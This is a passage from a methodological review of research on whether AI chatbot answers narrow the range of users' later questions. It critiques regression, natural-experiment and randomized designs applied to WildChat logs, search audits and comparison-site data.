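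Other audits found that AI answers often cite sources missing from ordinary search results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared three Google products on 7,439 queries. AI Overviews returned an average of 9.24 sources and Gemini 9.68, compared with 8.75 for ordinary search. On average, any two of the products shared only 11–18% of their combined sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that nearly 30% of the websites cited in the Overviews were missing from the first page of results beneath them. Kirsten and colleagues put the share missing from the top ten results at 53%, and the share missing from the top 100 at 27%. A person who reads both the summary and the results below it could therefore encounter more sources than the results alone would provide.

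Different sources aren't necessarily more varied, though. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real Google queries to five systems. GPT-4o-mini with web search cited a median of three sources, and about 40 of its 100 most-cited websites were also among Google's top 100 (a Jaccard similarity of 0.25). Encyclopedias and other reference works made up 27.3% of its citations, compared with about 10% of ordinary Google results. Social media and forums made up 0.1% of its citations, compared with 13.4% of Google's results, so the bad sleeper would see almost nothing from other bad sleepers.

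A list of citations can also make an answer look broader than it is. Huang and colleagues found that when Google's AI Overviews cited forums such as Reddit, the forums supported less of the summary than the other sources cited with them, by 22 percentage points. They used a language model to estimate how much of a summary follows from each source.

Some of the websites that AI services cite may be AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot, reports that the 25 most-cited websites received 16–32% of each service's citations, and that at least 72% of websites received only one or two. It also reports that on five of the cited websites, every page the audit could collect was probably AI-generated. Counting websites may therefore make the citations look more widely spread than they are, because these five count as independent sources even if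 similar models wrote their text.

### Experts and libraries

None of these studies used human experts or a library as the baseline; the closest comparison is with Wikipedia. Wright and colleagues checked which of the models' claims also appeared there, for topics connected with eight countries. For five of the countries, the claims that matched English Wikipedia were more varied than those that matched the local-language edition, and the reverse wasn't clearly true for any country. Someone who asks in English about another country's history may therefore miss what people there have written about it. The comparison doesn't establish whether Wikipedia as a whole is broader than the answers.

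Another baseline is the full set of valid answers. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, used this baseline in two subject areas and found that leading models often returned the same few standard answers from a large valid set. An expert would also leave out valid answers, so this result doesn't show whether the models are narrower than experts. A doctor might mention the breathing disorder that the chatbot omitted, or might mention only the causes they usually treat. A researcher could test this by asking several doctors the same questions and counting the claims in their replies, comparing one doctor's reply with one AI answer and a group of doctors' replies with many AI answers.

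## Estimating the effect from one turn of a chat to the next

Narrow answers can start a feedback loop only if they change what people ask next. Yu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that they do. They found that the diversity of a ChatGPT answer slightly predicts the diversity of the user's next question, but the same association would appear if people stayed on their subject and ignored the answers. Better analyses of the same logs could rule out some of this alternative explanation, but not all of it.

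### The regression

Yu and colleagues randomly sampled up to 2,000 conversations from each calendar week of the current WildChat release, for a total of 234,839 from 2023 to 2025. The weekly cap keeps the busiest months from dominating the sample. However, about two-fifths of the weeks fall after August 2024, a period that Hicke and Tomlinson left out of their main WildChat analysis because of large spikes in templated, automated prompts. Yu and colleagues don't mention removing such prompts.

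They scored each question and answer by its distance from a centre, and then estimated

next question's score = constant + b × (answer's score) + c × (current question's score) + error.

The current question is included because an unusual question tends to draw an unusual answer and may also be followed by another unusual question. The estimate of b implies that when an answer's score is one standard deviation higher, the next question's score is 0.50% higher. Yu and colleagues also averaged the question scores at each turn and found that the average fell by 4.6% from turn 0 (the opening question) to turn 70.

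Both numbers are small as percentages. An answer two standard deviations above average, roughly the top 2%, comes before a question that scores only 1% higher. A fall of 4.6% over 70 turns is about 0.07% per turn, and few people ask more than a handful of questions. But whether 0.50% is small also depends on how much question scores vary, and the paper doesn't report their standard deviation. For scores near 1, 0.50% is about 0.005. That would be a quarter of a standard deviation, a respectable effect, if the standard deviation were 0.02, but it would be negligible if the standard deviation were 0.1.

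The association between answers and questions is also too weak to account for much of the fall. Suppose c is 0.5, so half of any change in one question's score carries over to the next. If answers became one standard deviation narrower and stayed that way, question scores would eventually fall by 0.50% / (1 − 0.5) = 1%. For question scores to fall by 4.6%, answers would have to become 4.6 standard deviations narrower.

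What the 4.6% means depends on which centre Yu and colleagues used for single turns, and the paper doesn't say. There are three possibilities:

- **One centre for all questions.** Late questions are then more typical of WildChat as a whole. Messages such as "continue" or "make it shorter" could produce this result, whatever the conversation is about.
- **One centre for each turn number.** Different people's questions are then more alike at turn 70 than at turn 0. Part of the fall would be automatic, because the members of a small group lie closer to their own average. If only 11 conversations reached turn 70, this alone would lower the typical score by about 4.7%.
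- **One centre for each conversation.** Only in this case would the fall show one person's questions closing in on a subject.

The paper also doesn't report how many conversations had a second question, or whether its confidence intervals account for the similarity between steps in the same conversation. Treating 70 steps from one conversation as 70 independent observations would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

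### How a fixed subject can look like an effect

Suppose that every conversation has a fixed subject, and let z be how unusual that subject is. The user never changes the subject and takes no notice of the answers. Each question and each answer scores z plus some noise of its own:

current question = z + noise₁
answer = z + noise₂
next question = z + noise₃

Let z and the three noises be independent, each with a variance of 1. The current question and the answer then each have a variance of 2, and any two of the three scores have a covariance of 1. The regression coefficients b (on the answer) and c (on the current question) must satisfy

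2c + b = 1 and c + 2b = 1,

so b = c = 1/3. The answer "predicts" the next question even though it has no effect on it. (This is an illustration, not a re-analysis of WildChat, and the value of 1/3 comes from the variances chosen.)

Controlling for the current question doesn't solve the problem because that question is only a noisy measure of the subject. The answer is a second noisy measure, so it adds information about what the user will ask next. Adding more controls reduces the problem only slowly. If a researcher also controlled for the nine questions before the current one, the coefficient on the answer would still be 1/12.

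Some real conversations look much like this. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) read 50 conversations from WildChat and another public collection and found three common structures. One was an opening prompt, such as a pasted reading passage, followed by questions about it. If the passage is about a rare disease of parrots, every question and answer will be unusual, even if the answers don't influence the questions.

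An answer is also a good second measure of the subject because chatbots follow their users closely. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measured this in WildChat conversations with two to ten exchanges. For each of 100 common nouns, it compared how often one side used the noun just after the other side had used it with how often that side used it overall. In English, the average difference was 0.442 for ChatGPT following the user and 0.141 for the user following ChatGPT. A shared subject can raise both numbers, since a user and a chatbot discussing a database will both say "table", but it doesn't obviously explain why one is about three times the other.

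Creative writing shows a similar imbalance. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (Fundal and Bizzoni, 2026) analyzed 87 stories that people and AI models wrote together, taking turns of about 25–30 words. The average correlation in emotional tone was 0.232 between a person's turn and the model's next one, but 0.091 between a model's turn and the person's next one. People also introduced more new material than the models, which mostly elaborated on what was there. If chats are similar, much of the resemblance between an answer and the questions before and after it comes from the user.

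### Which conversations reach turn 70

Jin and colleagues report that more than 60% of WildChat conversations consist of one question and one answer. These conversations count toward the average only at turn 0. Conversations in the current release average 1.6 exchanges, so at most 2.3% of them could have 71 questions, and the true share must be far lower. The 4.6% fall may therefore be a difference between nearly everyone and a few unusual users.

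Very little selection can produce a fall of this size. Suppose 92% of conversations score 1.00 throughout and end early, while the other 8% score 0.95 throughout and go on past turn 70. The average falls 4.6%, from 0.996 at turn 0 to 0.95 at turn 70, although no conversation's score has changed.

Long conversations differ from short ones in topic and in how often they succeed. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a study where participants reported whether their chats had succeeded, coding conversations averaged 5.32 turns and conversations about planning and advice averaged 2.81. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user turns, compared with 3.12 for successful ones. The average at turn 70 could therefore include an unusually large share of people who are still trying to fix something, and their questions would be narrow whatever the answers were like.

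A researcher could address this by following the same conversations throughout, comparing the first and tenth questions in every conversation with at least ten, then doing the same for conversations with at least 20. If the fall disappears, selection caused it. If it remains, the questions in those conversations became more typical or more alike, depending on which centre is used, but topic persistence could still be the reason.

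Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, ran a simpler check on 1,319 WildChat conversations with GPT-4o. Before testing whether users' style drew closer to the model's over ten turns, they checked whether the two styles were more similar overall in longer conversations. The correlation between length and similarity was only 0.011. This is reassuring for their own result, but it is weak evidence about the 4.6% fall, because they measured style and had already excluded every conversation with fewer than five exchanges.

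### Comparing a conversation with itself

A researcher can improve the regression in the same way, by checking whether a parrot owner's questions were more varied after the broader answers they received, rather than comparing the parrot owner with a programmer. To do this, the researcher subtracts each conversation's average from its scores before running the regression. In the illustration, z is the same throughout a conversation, so the subtraction removes it and the coefficient on the answer falls from 1/3 to zero. The subtraction also removes stable differences between users, including the habits of phrasing that Zhu and colleagues found people form in their first few chats.

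Comparing turns within a chat doesn't control for a purpose that changes during the conversation. Someone planning a holiday may begin by looking for ideas and end by checking train times. Their questions and the answers both become narrower, so the comparison will show an association between the two.

Subtracting averages also creates a bias in short conversations. A conversation with two questions has only one step from an answer to a next question, so there is nothing to compare it with. With three questions there are two steps, and the second question is the outcome of the first step and the starting point of the second. If that question happens to be unusually diverse, the next one will probably be less so, which makes it look as if diverse questions make later ones narrower. With independent noise and no real effects, the coefficient on the current question would be −1/2. For a conversation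 with T steps it would be −1/T, which is still −0.1 after ten steps.

The coefficient on the answer does not have this bias in the illustration, because the noise in the answer is unrelated to any question. Real chatbots, however, respond to everything the user has asked so far. Suppose that each answer's score also includes the noise from all the questions up to that point. In a conversation with three questions, the coefficient on the answer would then be −1/5. A researcher could conclude that broad answers narrow later questions when they have no effect, or miss a real effect in the opposite direction. Keeping only long conversations reduces the bias, but it brings back the problem of who has long conversations. A sensible compromise is to report results separately by conversation length and to run the same code on simulated conversations in which answers have no effect.

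### Breadth within an answer

The regression needs a measure of breadth within each answer, such as its number of distinct claims, because distance from the centre can't show whether someone who reads about three causes of bad sleep will ask about fewer things than someone who reads about eight.

This change also removes some of the false association, because an unusual subject makes every message about it unusual but doesn't necessarily make an answer about it broad.

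Users partly determine the breadth of the answers they get. A person who asks for ten possible causes of insomnia will get a broad answer and probably wants to explore, while one who asks whether tea contains caffeine will get a narrow answer and may be nearly finished. It helps to control for the type of request and, because long answers contain more claims, for the answer's length, but neither control accounts for why the user asked.

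The outcome also needs a new measure, because a single question has little breadth. A researcher could count the topics in the user's next five questions, but this again excludes everyone who stops sooner. Recording only whether the next question raises a topic the user hasn't mentioned before is less informative, but it works for any conversation with at least two questions, so it keeps far more people in the study.

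### Answers that the user never saw

If an answer affects the next question, it should predict that question better than an answer from someone else's conversation does. A placebo check can test this by replacing each answer with one the user never read and rerunning the analysis. Any association that remains can't be an effect of reading the answer.

Chen and colleagues used such swaps to study style. They compared the pronouns, articles and other function words in each user message with those in the answer before it and in a random answer from another conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1, users' messages were 0.037 more similar to the answer they had just read than to the random one. GPT-4o's answers were 0.068 more similar to the user's last message than to another user's. The researchers also repeated the analysis with ten different random draws, which is worth copying because it checks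 that the results don't depend on which conversations were picked.

The swapped answers were random and could be about anything, so part of the difference between real and swapped answers reflects the subject. The difference on the user's side was 0.055 for coding and 0.061 for creative writing, but only 0.018 for a mixed category that included translation, brainstorming and role-play. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger differences to the topic. They also found that users' writing became more like the model's over successive turns only in its use of words like "I" and "you". This change in style doesn't show whether people asked about a narrower range of things.

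A test for narrowing should therefore take its replacement answers from conversations on the same topic, ideally from the same point in the conversation and after a similar question. This removes the influence of the topic, but not of anything particular to one user. In the illustration, if half the variance of z comes from the broad topic and half from the user's own purpose, an answer swapped in from the same topic would have a coefficient of about 0.13, compared with 1/3 for the real answer. The difference of about 0.20 would look like an effect of reading the answer, even though the illustration includes no such effect.

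The closest match for an answer would be another answer to exactly the same opening question. Chatbots give varied answers to identical prompts, so two people who ask the same question may, by chance, get different answers. If the model version and settings are also the same, differences in their next questions could be due to the answers. Finding enough such pairs is difficult because many of the identical prompts in WildChat come from automated scripts.

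Another placebo check runs the analysis backwards in time. An answer can't affect a question that the user asked before it, so a researcher can "predict" each question from the previous question and the answer to the next one. In the illustration this gives 1/3, the same as the forward regression, because a fixed subject produces both results.

With real logs, a coefficient near zero in this check would be good evidence against a fixed subject. A large one would be ambiguous, because chatbots use the earlier conversation when they write later answers, which can then carry traces of earlier questions and answers. Huang and colleagues describe a user who asked for code to group data by one method and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting from its earlier code that didn't belong in the new version. A researcher who runs the check should expect some backward association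 and should not simply subtract it from the forward one.

### What people do after a reply

All these methods use scores. Another approach is to read the follow-up questions and record how each one relates to the answer. Several studies have sorted large numbers of these questions, usually with the help of a language model.

Jin and colleagues labelled messages from people they had recruited to work on tasks of their choice. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) labelled messages from WildChat. *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (Shen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined 250 exchanges with an assistant for Adobe's marketing software. The table leaves out opening messages for the first two datasets, which requires recalculating the published shares.

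| Who was asking | New or unrelated request | Builds on what came before | Revises, varies or repeats a request | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited users | 17% | 76% | 7% | – |
| WildChat users | 55% | no such category | 43% | 2% |
| Users of Adobe's assistant | 36% | 41% | no such category | 23% |

The share of new requests ranges from 17% to 55%, but much of this range probably comes from differences in how "new" is defined. The WildChat scheme has no category for building on an earlier request, and its "new" category includes significantly different variations of the previous task. The bad sleeper's question about whether tea counts would probably be labeled "new". The recruited users also had ten minutes for each task, which gave them a reason to stay on it. These figures therefore don't establish that WildChat users change the subject more often than other people.

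A question can also build on an earlier task without following up on the AI's answer. Of the 41% for Adobe's assistant, only 11 points were questions that followed up on the response itself, such as by asking about one of its steps. The other 30 points were questions that expanded on related topics, which the user might have had in mind all along.

It is also possible to miss an answer's influence, because a message can make sense on its own and still depend on the previous answer. For example, a user might ask "Which green tea has the least caffeine?" only because the previous answer mentioned green tea. Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of user messages in multi-turn conversations made sense without any of the earlier conversation, but earlier answers may still have influenced those messages.

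In *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied Cue, a conversational search engine from the Korean company Naver. They separated follow-ups that adjust the user's own query from those that respond to the answer, which is close to the distinction that matters here. In 2,061 exchanges from real use, the most common follow-up asked for more information related to the response. The next most common were changing a condition in the original query and adding or specifying one. So people commonly do both, but the exact balance is uncertain. The language model's labels for these actions matched human labels only 71% of the time, and the model was instructed to put ambiguous cases in the query category, which would make answers look less influential than they are.

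Kim and colleagues also had trained evaluators rate how well each answer met the user's needs. The ratings were lower when the next question replaced or excluded a condition. A user who asks nearly the same thing again may therefore be trying to get a better answer, and embedding scores can't be used to tell that user from one whose curiosity has narrowed. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) gives a separate label to messages that answer a clarifying question from the assistant. These replies stay on the assistant's subject because the assistant asked for them, so a study of question diversity should analyze them separately from users' own questions.

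### Where the words of a follow-up come from

A more specific test is whether a follow-up takes its terms from the answer. For each follow-up, a researcher lists the topics or nouns that the user hasn't mentioned before and counts how many appear in the answer the user just read. Repeating the count with a swapped answer on the same topic gives a baseline. If 40% of the new terms appear in the real answer and 25% in the swapped one, the 15-percentage-point difference is a rough estimate of how much people pick up from the answer.

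The noun results from Blevins suggest that users do pick up ChatGPT's words, but not at an unusual rate. The score for users following ChatGPT was 0.141, only slightly above the 0.132 for everyday conversations between people and the 0.103–0.104 for technical support chats. As conversations went on, the score showed no significant trend in English and fell slightly in Spanish and Chinese. One would expect it to rise if answers influenced questions more with each turn. But the test covered only the 100 most common nouns in each language, such as "time", "data" and "user" in English, and a new subject would usually involve rarer ones.

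Even clear evidence that people borrow words from an answer wouldn't show that the answer narrows their questions. People can borrow words from a broad answer and go on to ask about many things, and they can react to an answer without repeating any of its words. It is more useful to compare what people ask after an answer that mentions a topic with what they ask after one that leaves it out. Suppose that 12% of people ask about snoring after an answer that mentions it, and 3% do so after an answer that doesn't. If the second group asks about as many new topics overall as the first, the omission has changed what they ask about but not the range of their questions. If the second group asks about fewer new topics overall, the omission has narrowed their questions.

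A study could make this comparison with existing logs. It should include follow-ups that don't clearly draw on the answer, because excluding them would guarantee a connection between answers and questions. Even then, the chatbot may have mentioned snoring because the user wrote that their partner sleeps in another room, and that user was already more likely to ask about snoring. Ruling this out requires answers that differ for reasons unrelated to the user, as they might after a model update or in an experiment.

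## Using model updates and other outside changes in the logs

Researchers can estimate cause and effect without running a trial by using a natural experiment, which is a change that the users studied did not choose. Model updates are the obvious candidates in chat logs, because when a company replaces one version of a model with another, everyone starts getting answers from the new version, whatever they ask. Qiu and colleagues found that the range of moral, political and religious subjects in people's messages to ChatGPT models tended to turn downward at such updates. This is only weak evidence of a feedback loop, because an update changes much more than the breadth of the answers.

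### Why an unchosen change helps

Suppose a chatbot lists eight causes of bad sleep on Monday and, after an overnight update, only three on Tuesday. The people who ask on Tuesday are no more likely to already suspect coffee than the people who asked on Monday. If their follow-up questions differ, the update is probably the reason. Without an update, someone may get a list of three causes because they asked a narrow question.

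A researcher can turn this comparison into an estimate for breadth by dividing one change by the other:

effect per cause listed = change in follow-up questions / change in the number of causes listed.

If the update removes five causes and the share of people who next ask about a new topic falls from 40% to 30%, the estimate is 2 percentage points per cause. This estimate is valid only if the update affects follow-up questions solely through the number of causes. An update that also makes answers shorter, friendlier or more accurate probably breaks this condition, and the logs alone can't show whether it holds.

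### The regression kink design

A regression kink design looks for a change of slope at a known point. It is a relative of the more common discontinuity design, which looks for a jump in level, as *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) explains. A standard example, which *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) discusses, is unemployment benefit that depends on earlier earnings. Suppose weekly benefits rise by 50 cents for each extra dollar of past weekly earnings until they reach a cap. To estimate how benefits affect time out of work, a researcher would:

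1. Take people whose earnings were just below or just above the point where the cap begins.
2. Fit a line or curve on each side, relating time out of work to earnings.
3. Subtract the slope below the cap from the slope above it. If time out of work rises by 0.03 weeks per dollar of earnings below the cap and 0.01 above it, the change is −0.02.
4. Divide by the change in the slope of benefits, which is −0.5. The result is 0.04 extra weeks out of work per dollar of weekly benefit.

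The estimate is causal if, without the cap, time out of work would have varied smoothly with earnings.

Qiu and colleagues replaced earnings with the calendar date and the cap with the date of a model update. They fitted a polynomial to question diversity on each side of the update and tested whether the coefficients differed. If diversity rose by 0.002 per month before an update and fell by 0.003 per month after it, the kink would be −0.005 per month. Six months after the update, diversity would be 0.03 below the old trend.

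They did not carry out the fourth step, so their result is a change in the trend of people's questions, not an effect per unit of answer diversity. The model version also changes abruptly on the day of the update, which would normally call for a discontinuity design. A kink design makes sense if the effect depends on how long people have used the new version, because that time is zero before the update and grows by one day each day afterwards.

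*Linear programming approach to nonparametric inference under shape restrictions* (2021) warns that kink designs often give wide confidence intervals because slopes are hard to estimate. When straight lines are fitted to evenly spread data, halving the time window multiplies the standard error of a level by about 1.4 and that of a slope by about 2.8.

A wider window reduces this noise but can create a false kink. *Optimized Inference in Regression Kink Designs* (2021) addresses this kind of smoothing bias. If diversity follows the smooth curve −at², where t is months since the update, straight lines fitted to the h months before and after the update have slopes of ah and −ah, which gives an apparent kink of −2ah. A polynomial can follow such a simple curve, but it makes the estimate noisier. A useful check is to run the same test on many dates without an update and count how often it finds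 a kink. Qiu and colleagues don't report such a check.

### Three version switches in WildChat

Qiu and colleagues began with 837,989 WildChat conversations from 167,062 users over 12 months and removed the templated ones, leaving 740,180. A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, separately for the user and the assistant, 5,446,744 in total. The main analysis kept only the 2.5% judged most value-laden, meaning related to morality, politics or religion, because the researchers thought a loss of variety would be most worrying there.

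They could test three switches. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed to a version dated June 2023 and later to one dated January 2024, and GPT-4 changed to a preview version dated January 2024. They could not test an earlier GPT-4 switch because GPT-4 conversations are missing from July to November 2023. They dated each switch by when the WildChat site changed versions. This was usually later than OpenAI's release, so publicity about the release is a less likely cause of any break.

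Three of the six measures were lineage diversity, calculated for all conversations, for conversations without templates, and for value-laden concepts only. The other three were topic entropy, Jaccard distance and depth diversity, all for value-laden concepts. Depth diversity depends on how close to the root of the concept tree the branches of two randomly chosen concepts meet.

Overall, lineage diversity of value-laden concepts, the main measure, fell over time in GPT-4 conversations and rose in GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations. The rise for GPT-3.5 Turbo depends on the measure, since depth diversity fell for the same concepts. The trend also depends on filtering, since across concepts of all kinds, lineage diversity for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell when the data included templated messages and rose when it did not.

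The breaks at the switches were more consistent, and on the main measure all three were downward and statistically significant. At the switch to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the breaks on the other five measures were also significant. At the switch to its January 2024 version, only two of the six breaks were significant, and one of those came from data that included templates. Topic entropy turned upward at that switch (p = 0.06).

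A population's questions can change because the people in it change, so Qiu and colleagues also followed heavy users individually. They related each user's diversity in each period to the number of version updates so far. The controls included the user, the date, language, message length and how far the user was through their time on the site. Qiu and colleagues describe these users as the most active 1%, which would be about 1,670 people, but each regression includes only 181 to 272.

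The published estimates are on different scales, so the table shows each one divided by the standard deviation that remains, within and between users, after accounting for the other variables.

| Measure | Users | Change per update (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, value-laden (main measure) | 181 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| Topic entropy, value-laden | 227 | −0.11 | 0.035 |
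| Jaccard distance, value-laden | 227 | −0.11 | 0.03 |
| Depth diversity, value-laden | 272 | −0.001 | 0.98 |
| Lineage diversity, without templates | 272 | −0.04 | 0.35 |
| Lineage diversity, all conversations | 197 | −0.03 | 0.50 |

All six estimates are negative, but only two are significant, and the main one is not. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were independent, because they all come from the same logs and the same tree of concepts.

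The small number of updates is a bigger limitation. The regression for the main measure has 3,556 observations, but all users of a model got each update on the same date, so an unrelated event near that date could have affected them all. The count of updates also rises over time, and controlling for a straight-line trend doesn't fully separate the updates from other changes over time if the real trend is curved.

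### What a break at an update can mean

Qiu and colleagues interpret the breaks as signs of a loop in which models learn from people and then influence them. They also model beliefs and simulate this process. For the loop to have caused the breaks, the new model version must have learned from recent user data, given narrower answers as a result, and thereby narrowed people's questions. The kink test covers only the questions, so it doesn't establish what the new version learned from or whether its answers were narrower than the previous version's.

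A better model can change how people ask even if it has learned nothing from them. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,893 people to different versions of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, without telling them which. Each person had at least ten attempts to reproduce a target image. People given DALL-E 3 wrote 24% longer prompts than people given DALL-E 2, and were more likely to reuse or refine their previous prompt. A diversity score would probably count that reuse as narrowing. The experiment covered only images and lasted about 20 minutes.

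The method in that experiment could also fill a gap in the WildChat analysis. Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts written for each version on the other version as well, which separated the effect of the model from that of people's adaptation. A researcher could put questions from before an update to both the old and new versions and count the distinct claims in the answers. If the new answers were just as broad, a fall in question diversity would need another explanation.

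The mix of users and tasks can also change around an update. Hicke and Tomlinson did not repeat the kink analysis, but they found large changes in what WildChat users asked for. Requests to generate text rose from 22.8% of conversations at the start to 55.3% by September 2024, while simple factual lookups fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. A gradual shift shouldn't produce a kink on a particular date, but it can bend the trend enough for a test to find one. Qiu and colleagues found that diversity tended to fall with use among heavy users and rise among light users. They suspected that some people who found the answers unhelpful had stopped using the service, which would also change the mix of users.

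Automated messages may also contribute to the main result. Qiu and colleagues filtered out templated conversations and found stronger support for the hypothesis when they put them back in. Templates the filter missed, such as less common ones and those that begin with varying text, could have the same effect.

The researchers' method of extracting concepts could create a break by itself. The language model read the whole conversation before listing the user's concepts, and it was instructed to include related concepts as well as explicit ones. In the example in its instructions, "spirituality" is on the user's list although only the assistant had used the word. The paper doesn't specify whether the diversity scores include these related concepts. If they do, narrower answers could make the user's side look narrower even when people asked the same things. Extracting concepts from the user's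 messages alone would remove this problem.

Other events near the date of an update can have the same effect as the update. Qiu and colleagues argue that other AI companies' releases didn't coincide with these switches. But elections, wars and religious holidays can change how often people mention value-laden subjects, and the June 2023 version arrived around the end of the school year in many countries. Such events can have an effect quickly. Liu and Shu found that political news made Reddit comments more alike for a week or two.

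Opening questions can help test some of these explanations. Someone who starts a conversation on the day of a switch hasn't yet read anything from the new version. An immediate drop in the diversity of opening questions would therefore suggest a change in who was using the site, or an outside event. A drop that first appeared only in follow-up questions would fit an effect of the answers, and a slow decline in opening questions would fit a change in habits. Qiu and colleagues pooled all of a user's messages, so their results can't distinguish these patterns.

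Another test is to track subjects that become rarer. If models pass on what they learn from users, a subject that became rarer in users' messages before training should next become rarer in the new version's answers, and then in people's later questions. There is no reason to expect a general improvement in the model to produce that order.

The paper calls its results "early-stage evidence" and acknowledges that other changes over time could explain them. It also says that the reason for the drops is not yet certain. It recommends randomized trials, either by companies that run chatbots or by outside researchers using a browser extension that alters the answers people see.

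A different change of model seemed to have the opposite effect, at least on wording. Zhu and colleagues studied 246 WildChat users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Before the move, each person's phrasing had settled down. Their first requests to GPT-4 differed more from their last requests to GPT-3.5 than those last requests differed from one another. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as renewed exploration, but someone who went from always writing "please write" to always writing "write me" would produce the same result without exploring. These users also chose to switch, perhaps because they had a new kind of task, so this is not strictly a natural experiment.

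### Random models on comparison sites

On a comparison site, people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. If the site picks the models at random, the user's purpose can't explain why one person got broader answers than another. People using the site on the same day also get different models, which avoids the main weakness of a switch date.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) released 24,069 such conversations with models that search the web, collected over seven weeks from 11,650 users. The paper compares which answers people preferred, but the 22.4% of conversations with more than one turn could also show what people asked next. A researcher would first need to know how the site chose each pair of models, since it may have drawn some more often or added some later.

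Two of the models in the data, Perplexity's Sonar Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o, each ran with both a medium and a high setting for how much web material they take in. Models cited more sources at the high setting. Comparing one model's two settings would isolate the effect of breadth better than comparing different models, which also differ in style, accuracy and speed. The length of a model's answers might still change with the setting, though.

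The number of conversations limits what this design could detect. If the 13 models appeared equally often, each would be in about 3,700 conversations, of which about 830 would have a follow-up. If about half of follow-ups raise a new topic, a comparison between two settings of one model would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points and would usually miss a much smaller one.

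Even with random assignment, comparing only the people who ask a follow-up can bias the result, because a broad answer may satisfy some people, who then leave. Counting everyone avoids this bias. The outcome could be whether a person asked about a new topic, with those who left counted as "no" and their share reported separately.

Some limits come from the site itself. Users see two answers side by side, so a narrow answer may do little to narrow their next question when a broader one is next to it. The relevant measure is therefore the breadth of the two answers together. Many visitors also come to test the models, and they may choose follow-ups that help them decide which is better. The results might not carry over to someone who sees only one answer and wants help with a problem such as insomnia.

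### Chance differences between regenerated answers

A chatbot generates its words partly at random, so some of the variation in its answers is due to chance. A researcher can use this random variation even when no two users in the log asked the same thing.

For each answer in the log, the researcher gives the same model version the same conversation up to that point, generates, say, 20 new answers, and calculates

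luck = breadth of the answer the user saw − average breadth of the new answers.

If the new answers list five causes on average and the user saw eight, their luck is +3. The researcher then tests whether people with better luck asked about more new topics. What the user wanted can affect the average, since it shapes what they wrote, but it can't affect the luck. The chatbot has only the conversation to go on, and that is the same for all 21 answers. (If the chatbot also stores information about the user, the researcher has to include that too.)

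This design handles confounding by the user's purpose better than any statistical control based on the text. It also works at every turn, so it could show whether the effect of answers grows or fades during a conversation. It can't completely isolate the effect of breadth, because an answer that happens to list more causes will usually also be longer.

This design is hard to carry out because the researcher needs the exact model version and settings, and companies retire old versions. It therefore suits openly released models, or companies studying their own logs. It also needs a lot of data, because answers from one model tend to be similar, as Jiang and colleagues found. If luck accounts for a tenth of the variance in breadth, the study needs about ten times as many conversations as one that could use all the variance.

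Answers that users regenerate themselves are less suitable. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* counts unchanged repeats of a prompt as a separate kind of follow-up in WildChat, so researchers can find them. But people who ask again were probably unhappy with the first answer. If they repeat the prompt within the same conversation, the chatbot's input also includes its earlier reply, so the second answer isn't independent of the first. Exact repeats also can't be common late in a conversation, because 83% of user messages after the fifth turn refine the request or give feedback.

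### Outages and staggered releases

An outage can move people to a different model without their choosing it. When GPT-4 disappeared from WildChat between July and November 2023, its users could switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo or leave. A study could compare the same people's questions before, during and after the gap. If the model affected the range of their questions, that range should have changed when GPT-4 disappeared and changed back when it returned, which a steady trend can't explain. However, GPT-4 came back as a newer version, and the people who stayed probably cared least about which model they used. A short outage is better because the same version returns and fewer people have time to leave.

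In a staggered release, some users get a new version or feature earlier than others. The comparison is then between two changes:

effect = change among those who have the new version − change among those still waiting.

Suppose the effective number of topics falls from 10 to 9 in countries that have the new version and from 10 to 9.6 in countries that are still waiting for it. The estimated effect is −1 − (−0.4) = −0.6. News and holidays that affect both groups equally cancel out, which can't happen if everyone switches on the same date. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful if a company starts with paying customers or with countries where use is growing fastest. Web search in ChatGPT is a real example of a staggered release, although it changed the interface as well as the answers.

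WildChat offers a small version of this comparison, because its two chatbots changed versions on different dates. When one switched, the other's logs could show how people's questions were changing without an update. The comparison is short for the June 2023 switch, because the GPT-4 data stop in July. The switches to the January 2024 versions are more promising, provided that few people moved from one chatbot to the other at the same time. If question diversity began to fall on both chatbots when only one had changed, the update would not be the cause.

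## Testing the effect by changing what people are shown

Experimenters can randomly change what people see and then record what they ask next. If the groups' questions differ, the users' purposes can't explain the difference. No published experiment appears to have varied the breadth of AI answers this way. The closest ones changed the framing of news headlines or the slant of a chatbot. They show that what people read can change their next query, but not whether it narrows the range of their queries.

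### Headlines and the next search

Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025), in *The Power of Framing*, asked 600 US adults to search for news on a page resembling Google News. Each person typed a query, saw three headlines, chose one to read and typed another query, for six rounds. A control group saw the top three results. Each of five other groups saw mainly headlines with one frame, meaning the angle a headline takes on its story: conflict, political strategy, human interest, single events or broad trends. For these groups, the researchers fetched up to 50 results per query, labelled each result's frame with a language model, and showed the top three that matched, filling any gaps at random.

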